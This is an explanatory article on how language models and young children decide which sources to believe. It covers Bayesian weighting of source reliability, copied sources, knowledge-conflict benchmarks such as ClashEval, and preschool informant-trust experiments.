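# How language models decide which sources in their context to believe

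## What selective trust is and how much a report should count

Selective trust means believing some sources more than others according to evidence of how reliable they are. People practise it from early childhood. It now matters for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because much of the information in their answers comes from text that other people wrote. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when American Airlines flight AA119 should land. The assistant searches the web and finds different arrival times on two flight-tracking websites, FlightView and FlightAware.

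The conflicting flight times in this example are real, although the assistant is imaginary. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared the data on 38 flight websites and 55 stock-market websites in 2011. For AA119 on 8 December of that year, the airline's own site listed a scheduled departure of 6:15 pm and arrival of 9:40 pm. FlightView listed the same times. FlightAware had the right departure time, but an arrival time that made no sense for a flight across the United States. The travel agency Orbitz had the wrong departure time and a third arrival time. The researchers had chosen flights and stocks because they expected clean data there, but they still found more than one value for 70% of the items.

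A model believes a source, in a measurable sense, when it gives the source's claim as its answer or assigns the claim a higher probability than it did before.

### Context, prior answers and conflicts

A model's context is the text it receives when it answers: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of tools such as a web search. A source is whoever or whatever a claim in the context comes from, such as a website, a professor or the user. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and adds them to the context before the model answers, which lets it handle questions about events that were not in its training data. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) splits this process into three decisions: what evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which retrieved passages to use.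 A failure in any of these can produce the same wrong answer, so a wrong answer alone does not show that the model trusted the wrong source.

A model also has knowledge from its training. Its prior answer is the answer it gives, and how confident it is, before it sees the source's claim. Researchers can measure this by asking the question without the claim. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked small models each multiple-choice question up to 500 times with no hint, and used the share of runs that ended in each option as the model's prior probability for that option.

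A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the context and the prior answer, called a context-memory conflict, or between two parts of the context, called an inter-context conflict. The AA119 case is an inter-context conflict, since no model has memorised the timetable for that evening. If a retrieved page names the previous holder of an office and the model learned the current holder's name in training, that is a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists conflicts within the model's own knowledge, which appear when a model answers the same question differently depending on the phrasing.

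Two texts can also disagree without either being wrong. Li and colleagues checked a sample of the disagreements by hand. On the stock websites, 46% came from differences in meaning (one site gives the dividend for a quarter, another for a year) and 34% from stale data. On the flight websites, plain errors were the main cause, at 56%, but another third arose because some sites count departure from the gate and others from take-off. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts within the context into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. A model should decide which source to believe when the conflict comes from misinformation, but when sources differ in perspective or level of detail, the better answer usually reports both accounts and explains how they differ. The seven models tested did not resolve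 such conflicts well. Although the order of evidence is rarely a reason to believe it, they favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the context.

### Why neither blind trust nor general doubt works

A model that believed everything in its context could not answer the traveller, because the two pages contradict each other. Given only one page, it could answer, but it would repeat any error on that page. A model that believed nothing in its context would avoid those errors, but it would have to guess the arrival time from memory.

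People face the same choice. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe that humans depend on what others tell them to a degree unknown in other animals, which exposes them to both accidental and deliberate misinformation. They propose that people manage this risk with a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for checking who is speaking and whether what they say holds together. This vigilance is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each pays some attention to where the others are going.

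Some philosophers and psychologists disagree, and hold that people accept what they hear by default and start to doubt only when something prompts them. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted them first. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to spend effort on learning that a Monishna is not a star, because nothing followed from it for them. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, the automatic acceptance disappeared. Default trust also faces a logical difficulty, because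 a hearer who examines claims only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances.

Checking the speaker means asking whether she has the information (competence) and whether she intends to share it (benevolence). Checking the content means comparing the claim with what the listener already believes. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, the listener can dismiss the report. If Gil looks about 22 and says he is 29, the listener can correct his estimate of Gil's age. The choice is harder when Lucy, who is usually right, puts Gil in his early thirties and the listener is fairly sure that he is younger. The listener then has to revise either his belief about Gil or his belief about Lucy, and to decide which, he needs to know how much her report should count. Probability theory gives an answer under some assumptions about how Lucy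 errs.

### What one endorsement is worth

Suppose a question has K answer options, exactly one of which is right. A source picks the right option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong options at random. The source endorses option X.

If X is right, the probability of this endorsement is r. If some other option is right, the source must have made an error, and the error must have landed on X out of the K − 1 wrong options. The probability of that is (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the endorsement is if X is right than if it is not:

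likelihood ratio = r(K − 1) / (1 − r)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the new odds of X are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The old odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of X. With four options, the ratio is 1 at r = 25%, so an endorsement from a source that does no better than a random guess should change nothing. At r = 90%, the ratio is 27. Below 25%, it is less than 1, so an endorsement counts against the option it names.

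| Accuracy r | Ratio, 2 options | A 30% claim becomes | Ratio, 4 options | A 30% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 12.5% | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | 1 | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 50% | 7 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 79% | 27 | 92% |

A report from a source of a given accuracy is stronger evidence when there are more options, because two sources that err at random will seldom choose the same wrong answer when there are many. The effect of a report also depends on how probable the option was beforehand. An endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 27 raises an option from 25% to 90%, but raises one that began at 1% only to 21%. A model that keeps its own answer after a reliable source contradicts it may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly, if it had good grounds for its confidence.

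*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used the same model of a source at Google to estimate the accuracy of web pages. Guo and colleagues use the four-option version as a benchmark and write it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, an endorsement adds log(3r/(1 − r)) to the option's log-odds, whatever they were before, and each further independent endorsement adds its own amount. A language model that follows the benchmark would therefore shift by the same amount in log-odds on every question for a given r. Two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or below.

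### Estimating reliability from a record

A source's r is seldom known, and more often one has to estimate it from a record of past answers. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gives models such a record for Oren and Teo, two informants in a fictional village who forecast the river's level each week for twenty weeks. One is right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. Guan swaps the names between versions, but in this example Oren is the better forecaster.

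The obvious estimate of Oren's accuracy is 18/20, or 0.90. This method fails with short records. A forecaster with two hits out of two would get an accuracy of 100% and an infinite likelihood ratio, so no contrary evidence could outweigh her claims. A common remedy is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. After k right answers out of n, the expected accuracy is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). Two out of two gives 0.75, Oren's 18 out of 20 gives 19/22, or 0.86, and Teo's 10 out of 20 gives 11/22, or 0.50.

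Suppose Oren and Teo each endorse a yes-or-no claim that starts at 30%. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Oren's likelihood ratio is 0.86/0.14, about 6.3, which raises the odds to 2.7 and the probability to 73%. Teo's ratio is 1, so the claim stays at 30%. Teo may be honest, but his forecasts on yes-or-no questions are no more informative than a coin toss. A forecaster with only 2 right out of 20 would be more useful than Teo, because her endorsement would lower the claim's probability to about 6%.

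Often nobody has marked a source's past answers as right or wrong. Dong and colleagues faced this problem with the web, where a page's accuracy depends on which facts are true, and the evidence for those facts comes from the pages themselves. Their basic procedure starts by giving every source the same accuracy, say 0.8, and uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable each claimed fact is. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts on it, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. This is possible because many pages cover the same facts, so a page that disagrees with most others on many points gets a low score. The researchers applied a refined version, which separates errors on the page from errors by the software that reads it, to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages. They note that popular pages aren't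 necessarily trustworthy, since gossip websites mostly rank high on measures based on links but few people would call them reliable.

### Several sources, and sources that copy

Suppose three sources, each with 70% accuracy, endorse a yes-or-no claim, and one source with 90% accuracy denies it. The claim starts at 50%, or odds of 1. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the three together multiply the odds by 12.7. The denial divides the odds by 9. The final odds are 1.41, a probability of 58.5%, so the three endorsements slightly outweigh the more accurate source's denial.

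That calculation multiplies the three ratios, which is legitimate only if the three sources err independently. If two of them copied the third, they would have agreed with it whether or not the claim was true, so their agreement adds no evidence. That leaves one ratio of 2.33 against a ratio of 9, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 20.6%. Even one copier among the three reverses the verdict, since two independent endorsements put the probability at 37.7%. One therefore has to know where the documents got their information before using their number as a measure of evidence.

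Copying is common enough to matter. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight websites that shared data, some of them by embedding another site's search form. In the two largest groups, with five and four sites, the shared data were right only 71% and 53% of the time. Taking the most frequent value as the truth gave the right answer for 86.4% of the flight items. Dropping all but one site from each group raised this to 92.7%. The gain on the stock websites was smaller, from 90.8% to 92.3%. The largest group there was eleven sites that all used one company's data, which were 92% accurate, so the copies mostly added votes for correct values.

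Huang points out that a search assistant may face the same situation when several retrieved pages derive from one article. Detecting the shared origin is harder than doing the arithmetic. Dong and colleagues treated their sources as independent because methods for finding copiers did not yet scale to billions of web sources.

### Weight of advice

The calculations so far concern a choice among fixed options. When the answer is a number, such as a price or a distance, researchers use a measure called weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from one's own estimate to the adviser's that the final answer covers:

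weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a model first estimates a river's length at 400 km, an adviser says 600 km, and the model settles on 450 km, the weight is 0.25, because the model moved a quarter of the way to the adviser's figure. A weight of 0 means that the model ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that it adopted the adviser's figure. When outside sources disagree, the starting point can be the other sources' estimate instead of the model's first estimate. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the starting point and unstable when the two are close.

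The right weight for an adviser's estimate depends on how large the adviser's errors are relative to one's own. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the adviser a weight equal to one's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. An adviser exactly as accurate as oneself should get a weight of 0.5, and one whose typical error is half as large as one's own should get 0.8. A low or high weight of advice is therefore not a mistake in itself.

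For yes-or-no claims, the measure can mislead. If Oren's endorsement counts as advice to put the probability at 100%, it should raise a claim's probability from 5% to 25%, from 30% to 73%, or from 90% to 98%. The corresponding weights are 0.21, 0.62 and 0.83, even though Oren's record and the rule for using it don't change. The log-odds shift by 1.85 in all three cases, so comparisons between models with different prior answers are safer on that scale.

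### What the calculation leaves out

The derivation assumed that errors fall at random, but motives bias them. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Suppose Joan calls every print she sells genuine, and 90% of them are. Her record is then 90% accurate, and the formula gives her endorsement a ratio of 9. But she would have called the print genuine either way, so the correct ratio is 1 and her endorsement is no evidence that it is genuine. If she admitted that a print was fake, that would be strong evidence. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference between these two statements.

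Honest sources can also make systematic errors. If everyone who gets a four-option question wrong falls for the same popular misconception, an endorsement of that option from a source that is 90% accurate has a likelihood ratio of 9, instead of the 27 it would have if errors were spread evenly. Dong and colleagues discuss a variant of their model that replaces the assumption of random errors with the observed frequency of each value. This variant accounts for popular errors but not for motives, because that requires knowing who gains from the claim.

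A source can be more accurate on some topics than on others. FlightAware's scheduled arrival times were often wrong in 2011, but its departure time for AA119 was right. Orbitz had that departure time wrong, though it was 98% accurate overall. Ideally, r would be separate for each topic, but Sperber and colleagues accept that people often rely on a general impression because tracking every topic takes too much effort. Even in principle, it can be unclear how much a record on one topic should count on another. In Guan's village, the forecasters later endorse explanations of a recurring fever, which one of them might blame on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground. Eighteen good river forecasts are some evidence of careful observation, which may carry over to goat pens. The formula cannot show how much the forecasts should count here, because r in the formula is already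 the source's accuracy on the question at hand. Guan therefore does not count it as an error when a model gives the record less weight for spirits than for goat pens.

Finally, some tasks are about what a source says, whether or not it is true. In Huang's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office. A model asked who holds the office today should look for something newer, but a model asked who holds it according to the passage should give the outdated name, however reliable or unreliable the passage is. Summaries, contract reviews and any question about a work of fiction are also about what the text says.

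Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built tests around this difference. They first recorded a model's answer to a question, such as that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, offered a plausible rival (the pull of Mars's gravity) or offered an absurd one (a dance party), and varied the instructions. When told to answer only from the passage, all six models did worse if it contradicted what they knew. GPT-5.2, the newest, had the largest gap, about 31 percentage points between agreeing and absurd passages. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible rival. Under both instructions, when the passage and the model's knowledge conflicted,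 the one it was told not to use made its answers less accurate. A test that reports how often a model follows a document, but not what instructions it had, cannot distinguish these failures from good judgement about the source.

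## How children decide whom to believe

A child who repeats what an adult told her may trust the adult, but she may also want to please him or have no other answer to give. To separate these explanations, developmental psychologists have two people contradict each other about something the child cannot check. If the two people differ only in the track records she has seen, and children consistently side with the same person, the difference in track records explains their choice.

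### Two informants and an unfamiliar object

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds short films. In each film, a man puts a familiar object on a table and asks two women in differently coloured shirts what it is called. One woman calls a brush a brush, for example, while the other calls it a plate. The experimenter paused the film and asked the child to name the object, to make sure the child knew it. After four objects, the experimenter asked which woman was not very good at answering.

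The man then brings out objects that small children can't name, such as a rubber squeegee. Before the women speak, the experimenter asks the child which woman she would like to ask. One woman says the squeegee is a toma, the other says it is a gobi, and the child has to decide whom to believe. Both words are invented, so her only guide is how well each woman did earlier. The researchers swapped the women's shirts for some of the children, so a liking for pink could not explain the result.

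*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) compared an informant who was always right with one who was always wrong. Three- and four-year-olds who correctly identified the reliable or unreliable woman in two separate tasks later believed the reliable one about the names of new objects. Children who did not consistently tell the two women apart chose between the new names indiscriminately. In a similar experiment, *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) found a preference for the accurate informant in four-year-olds but not in three-year-olds. The three-year-olds did prefer an accurate informant to one who admitted that she did not know the names.

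Pasquini and colleagues made the two women easier to tell apart by mentioning their shirt colours on every trial and keeping them in the same seats. They also varied the women's records of accuracy. The table shows how often children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave a new object. The last column gives the odds that she is right and the other woman wrong, calculated from the two records assuming a uniform prior and random errors.

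| Right answers out of four | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds | Odds for the better informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% | 25 to 1 |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% | 10 to 1 |
| 3 against 0, first experiment | 50% | 80% | 10 to 1 |
| 3 against 0, second experiment | 55% | 69% | 10 to 1 |
| 3 against 1 | 51% | 62% | 4 to 1 |

Records of 4 against 1 and 3 against 0 are equally strong evidence, yet the three-year-olds used the first and not the second. Whenever the better informant had made a mistake, their choices did not differ reliably from guessing. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust an informant only until her first error. Some children objected when asked which woman was not very good, because they thought neither was very good. The researchers reworded the question for the second experiment, but the three-year-olds still failed. One result does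 not fit this account. With records of 3 against 1, three-year-olds correctly judged which woman had done better more often than chance, but did not use that judgement when they chose a name.

Four-year-olds could have passed the first experiment with two crude rules: believe anyone who is always right, and disbelieve anyone who is always wrong. Neither rule applies when one informant has been right three times and the other once, but the four-year-olds still slightly favoured the more accurate informant. When they had to choose whom to ask, they picked her only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

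These results don't show whether four-year-olds count errors or track the proportion of answers that are wrong. Pasquini and colleagues propose a test with three informants, who are right on four of four, four of eight and none of four objects. A child who counts errors would trust the last two equally, since each has made four. A child who tracks proportions would prefer the one who was right on four of eight. The difference matters for sources with long records, because an encyclopaedia contains more errors than a stranger can make in two statements, even if a smaller proportion of its statements are wrong.

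It is also unclear whether children think a woman who calls a brush a plate is joking, lying or mistaken. Pasquini and colleagues describe a follow-up in which three- and four-year-olds still preferred the accurate informant a week later, so they probably had not taken the errors for a joke.

### Majorities

Many claims never get checked, so a child often doesn't know how accurate a speaker has been, but she can still notice who agrees with whom. In *Going With the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009), three women pointed to one unfamiliar object as the "modi" and a fourth woman pointed to another. A child guessing among the three objects on the table would choose the majority's object on an average of 1.33 of four trials. Three-year-olds chose it on an average of 2.69 trials and four-year-olds on 2.81.

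Two members of the majority then left, and the remaining one disagreed with the former dissenter about the names of new objects. Children favoured the woman from the majority on about 7 of 11 questions, where guessing would give 5.5, even though they had never learned whether the majority was right. Dong and colleagues' method for scoring web pages relies on a similar inference.

Children might have sided with the majority because three pointing fingers drew more attention to one object. Corriveau and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a majority of two and had the dissenter point with both hands. Children still sided with the majority, and afterwards they still preferred its remaining member to the dissenter.

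Children sometimes accept a majority's answer even when it contradicts what they can see. *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (Corriveau and Harris, 2010) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which adults judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Every child could pick out the longest of three lines when asked alone. The children then watched three women all point to a shorter one. They followed the women on 20% of trials in the first experiment and 26% in the second, compared with about a third for Asch's adults. Whenever the children answered wrongly, they chose the same line as the women.

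In the second experiment, after each judgement, the child chose a strip to bridge a river for a toy rabbit, which could bring her a better sticker if the strip was long enough. All 40 children chose the longest strip every time, including those who had just agreed with the women that a shorter one was longest. Those children apparently hadn't believed the answer they gave. Across the two experiments, Asian American children deferred to the majority on 31% of trials and white children on 18%. The difference was statistically significant only when the experiments were combined, and Corriveau and Harris attribute it to how strongly children feel they should respect a group's judgement.

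An informant's good record can also outweigh what children have seen for themselves, but it seldom does. Corriveau and Harris describe an experiment in which children saw an object's colour before it went into a box. Two informants then looked inside and both named a wrong colour. Only 11% of three-year-olds and 22% of four-year-olds believed the informant who had been right before, and almost none believed the other. Children defer more readily when what they see is ambiguous. When two-year-olds looked at a picture of a creature that was mostly fish, with a few features of a bird, they said it lived in the water, but if an adult had called it a bird, they said it lived in a nest.

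Young children give too much weight to agreement among informants when there is better evidence against it. *Learning from multiple informants* (Kim and Spelke, 2020) reviews experiments in which preschoolers accepted the consensus of informants who had been wrong before, and only six-year-olds preferred a dissenter with a good record. In another study, children under five sided with a group against a single person who had information the group lacked.

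### Agreement that comes from one observation

Kim and Spelke tested whether four-year-olds care where a consensus comes from. The informants were talking circles on a screen. A circle with two friends and a circle with none both looked into a box. The first whispered to her friends, who had not looked, and all three then reported the same object, such as a brush. The lone circle reported a key. Children tended to side with the three friends. In a second version, the friends stayed silent and the first circle gave her report three times. Children then showed no preference, so hearing a claim three times was not enough to persuade them.

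In a third version, the circle with friends did not look in the box. She said she would pretend to know what was in it and tell her friends what she was pretending. All three friends again agreed with her, but this time the children sided with the lone circle, who had looked.

Four-year-olds therefore discount agreement when they see that nothing supports it. The first version is less encouraging, because the three matching reports came from one look into the box, and the lone circle had also looked once. Kim and Spelke suggest that friends who repeat a report also vouch for the witness. In that case, their agreement is evidence only if they would have refused to repeat a report they doubted, and the children could not tell whether they would have. A direct test would compare three circles who had all looked with one who had looked and two who repeated her, but the experiments did not include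 this comparison. Each version had only 16 children, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

Adults make the same mistake, and it is clearer in them. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared agreement among independent primary sources with agreement that traced back to a single one. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both. People may fail to notice a shared origin, but at least part of the explanation is that they notice it and fail to use it, since the effect appeared even right after participants had said that independent agreement deserved more belief.

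### Status, expertise and help

Preschoolers start out favouring adults over other children and familiar people over strangers, preferences that aren't based on how accurate an informant has been. Jaswal and Neely (2006) found that children favoured another child over an adult once they had seen that the child was better informed. Corriveau and colleagues report that accuracy can also overturn the preference for familiar people. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) put accuracy in conflict with social identity and propose that children rely increasingly on past reliability during the preschool years.

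Someone's accuracy in one field may not predict their accuracy in another. Preschoolers ask for names from someone who has named objects correctly, and for help with repairs from someone who has repaired things. In Koenig and Jaswal (2011), children preferred a dog expert to an informant with no special knowledge for the names of dogs, but not for the names of artefacts. When one informant was incompetent about dogs, they avoided her on both subjects. Guan summarises this work as showing that children generalise incompetence across domains more readily than expertise. This asymmetry is reasonable if expertise comes from studying one subject, while mistakes about common things suggest carelessness or poor knowledge of the language. It can still be unfair to someone who makes mistakes about dogs only because they have never owned one. Landrum and Mills (2015) add that children expect even a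 specialist's knowledge to have limits.

Two informants with identical records can deserve different levels of trust. Einav and Robinson (2011) showed children two informants who gave correct answers, one unaided and the other with help. Four-year-olds preferred the unaided informant. Since both had answered correctly, these children must have considered how the informants got their answers. Their preference is sensible only if the help won't be available next time, because an informant who always has a good reference book at hand may be as reliable as one who has memorised it.

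### How strong is children's selectivity?

In the two-informant experiment, a child who rejects one name always has another to accept, so her choice does not show that she would doubt the inaccurate woman if nobody contradicted her. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) tested this with three-year-olds and a hidden sticker. An adult either told the child the wrong hiding place or silently marked it with an arrow. At first, all the children searched there. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the other place, but those who heard the adult kept being misled. The effect was stronger when children could see her as well as hear her.

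This seriously limits the earlier findings. The spoken claims and the arrow were equally wrong, and children lost a sticker each time they were misled, but they changed their response only to the arrow. Three-year-olds seem to trust speech specifically. They can still believe an inaccurate speaker who speaks alone, even if they prefer the more accurate speaker when two disagree.

The experiments are also small, often with about 20 children in each age group, mostly from preschools in a few American cities. Combining many of them gives a firmer estimate. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) did three meta-analyses of experiments on children aged three to six. They found medium-to-large effects in favour of both knowledgeable informants and informants with good social characteristics, such as being kind or belonging to the child's own group. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about 0.5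 standard deviations and a large one about 0.8. Four-year-olds favoured knowledgeable informants more than three-year-olds did.

The third meta-analysis covered cases in which one informant was more knowledgeable and another more socially appealing. Children aged four to six consistently chose the more knowledgeable informant, but three-year-olds did not. A preference for accurate informants is therefore well established from about four, but weaker and easier to override at three. These pooled effects describe choices between informants, so they do not show how children treat a speaker whom nobody contradicts, as in the sticker experiment.

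### Do children reason about informants?

Developmental psychologists disagree about what produces these preferences. Some think children make rational inferences about what an informant knows and intends. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) built a computational model of such a learner. The learner starts with assumptions about how likely people are to be knowledgeable and helpful, then uses each statement to revise beliefs about the speaker and the world together. If a woman calls a brush a plate, she probably either does not know the word or does not want to help, and either way her next word deserves less trust. The model reproduced children's use of accuracy, familiarity, consensus and bad intentions. To match the change between ages three and four, the researchers had to alter only the starting assumption about how helpful people are. Sobel and Kushnir (2013) also argue that children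 judge testimony by inferring what the speaker knows.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that simpler processes of attention and associative learning, which humans share with other animals, could explain much of young children's selective learning. A woman who calls a brush a plate contradicts an association the child has already learned. The child may come to associate her with something being wrong, and then attend less to her or remember her words less well. The child would later choose the other woman's word without thinking about what either woman knows.

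Simple accounts fit the choices of the three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments well. For example, a child could mark each informant as good or bad after the first mistake, without any theory of knowledge. The researchers also tested whether the children understood that other people can hold false beliefs. Scores on this standard test did not predict selective trust after controlling for age, and children who failed every question still preferred an informant who had made no errors. However, the researchers warn that the test was hard even for four-year-olds, and that another study did find a connection.

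Other results are harder to explain by association alone. Einav and Robinson's two informants were right equally often, and in Kim and Spelke's third version, children rejected a majority after its source said she was pretending. Neither finding rules out association completely, because a child might link the right answers to the person who gave the help, or favour whichever circle looked into the box.

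A better test is to give an informant an excuse for her mistakes. Children who reason about knowledge should forgive mistakes she made because she could not see, while children who simply trust a speaker less after any error should not. Nurmsoo and Robinson tested this in two 2009 papers and got different results. In one, children who had watched a speaker misname objects while blindfolded still avoided her names later, when she could see. In the other, which used a game of identifying hidden toys, children more often believed a puppet whose earlier mistakes had come from a lack of information than one who had been wrong with full information.

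Children who draw inferences about a speaker can also seem easily swayed. Preschoolers sometimes change an answer when an adult asks a neutral follow-up question. Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) point out that this can be rational, because the child may infer from the question that the adult thinks the answer is wrong. That inference makes much more sense if the adult knows the correct answer.

The evidence fits a mixture of mechanisms better than a single mechanism for all ages and tasks. In this mixture, a simple reaction to errors appears early, and children increasingly take into account what a speaker could have known. Both the associative and the rational accounts have trouble explaining the sticker experiment. A general associative process should learn from misleading speech just as it does from a misleading arrow, and a rational learner should eventually stop believing a speaker who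 is always wrong. Each account can explain the result only with the added assumption that children start with a strong trust in speech.

### The abilities these experiments separate

A child may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so a single score for selective trust would hide these differences. Researchers can test a language model for each ability in the table by writing the informants into its context, as Guan did with river forecasters.

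| Ability | What to hold constant | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Using a record | The informants' status and the new question | How often each was right |
| Tolerating occasional errors | The better informant's lead | Whether she has ever been wrong |
| Putting accuracy before status | The question | Whether the lower-status informant has the better record |
| Limiting expertise to its field | The expert and her record | The subject of the new question |
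| Judging how success came about | The number of right answers | Whether the informant had help |
| Recognising shared origins | The number of agreeing reports | How many informants observed the fact |
| Doubting a lone speaker | The absence of any contradiction | How often the speaker has been wrong |
| Excusing an error | The number of errors | Whether the informant could have known better |

Some tests also need to measure more than one kind of response, because children may trust a source in one response and not in another. Four-year-olds accepted names from an informant they had not chosen to consult, and children who agreed with a majority about which line was longest used a different one to build their bridges. A test for a model can likewise record which source it would consult, which claim it accepts and what it does in a task where a wrong belief leads to a worse result.

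## The model's own knowledge against documents and users

The earliest tests of what a language model believes used only one outside source. Researchers asked a question the model could already answer, gave it a passage that contradicted the answer, and recorded which one it followed. In 2021 the models often ignored the passage, but by 2024 they accepted false passages too readily. This change comes partly from the models and partly from better-written passages and different instructions.

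### From ignoring passages to accepting them

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Their main models were versions of T5, a Google language model, which they had trained to answer questions from a passage. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, such a model might still answer Germany. The researchers measured this with the memorisation ratio:

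memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Longpre and colleagues tested question-answering models on passages in which they had replaced the original answer with a different one. Across models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, larger models were more likely to give the original answer instead of the replacement. Models trained on news questions did so in up to 75% of cases. The researchers considered this a fault because the models were supposed to answer from the passage, and training on altered passages almost eliminated it.

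Later researchers questioned the test passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models several passages at once, with more realistic substitutes, and found that the models relied more on the text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, noticed that swapping a single name leaves clues to the original. After a swap, one passage named London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer, such as one saying that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has the royal palace. When such a passage was the only evidence, the eight models they tested, including GPT-4, usually gave the false answer.

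The same models tended to keep their original answer when they also received a passage that supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is a bias only if the model gives the supporting passage more weight than it deserves. If two conflicting passages are equally reliable, they cancel out under Bayes' rule, and the model should keep its original answer.

### Confidence and plausibility

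A model that always ignored its context would do perfectly on a test made up only of false passages. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore included questions that the models got wrong on their own, along with documents that could correct them. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each document by varying amounts. For example, a dose might become a tenth or ten times the true value, and the name Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

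The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer. The last column is the second rate minus the first, which measures how well the model distinguishes good documents from bad ones.

| Model | Adopts a wrong document when its own answer was right | Adopts a right document when its own answer was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 |
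| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted errors about twice as often as Claude Opus did, a difference that a test of corrections alone would not have shown.

All the models were more likely to reject a claim the further it was from their own answer. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o first answered 20 mg, though the correct figure is 30 mg. It accepted a figure of 45 mg from a document but kept its own answer when the document had 300 mg. This is a sensible use of prior knowledge, but it doesn't protect against small errors, such as a dose 50% too high, which can still harm a patient.

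Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of its first answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the model adopted the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Whether a model should rely more on its confidence depends on how well that confidence predicts whether its answer is right. GPT-4o's average confidence was 67.5%, and it was right 46.7% of the time without a document. Llama 3 was more confident, at 73.2%, but right only 22.8% of the time. If Llama 3 kept every answer it was confident about, it would reject many useful corrections.

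The researchers also tried a simple correction for this. They ranked the model's confidence in its answer with and without the document, each against its usual range, and kept the higher-ranked answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it wrongly kept its own answer more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

ClashEval contains far more errors than a normal document collection, so these rates do not show how often retrieval misleads models in ordinary use. Suppose a model is right 47% of the time by itself and its documents are right 95% of the time, independently of the model. When only one is right, it will be the document about 21 times as often as the model. Following the documents would then be reasonable, although a model that could recognise the rare bad document would do better.

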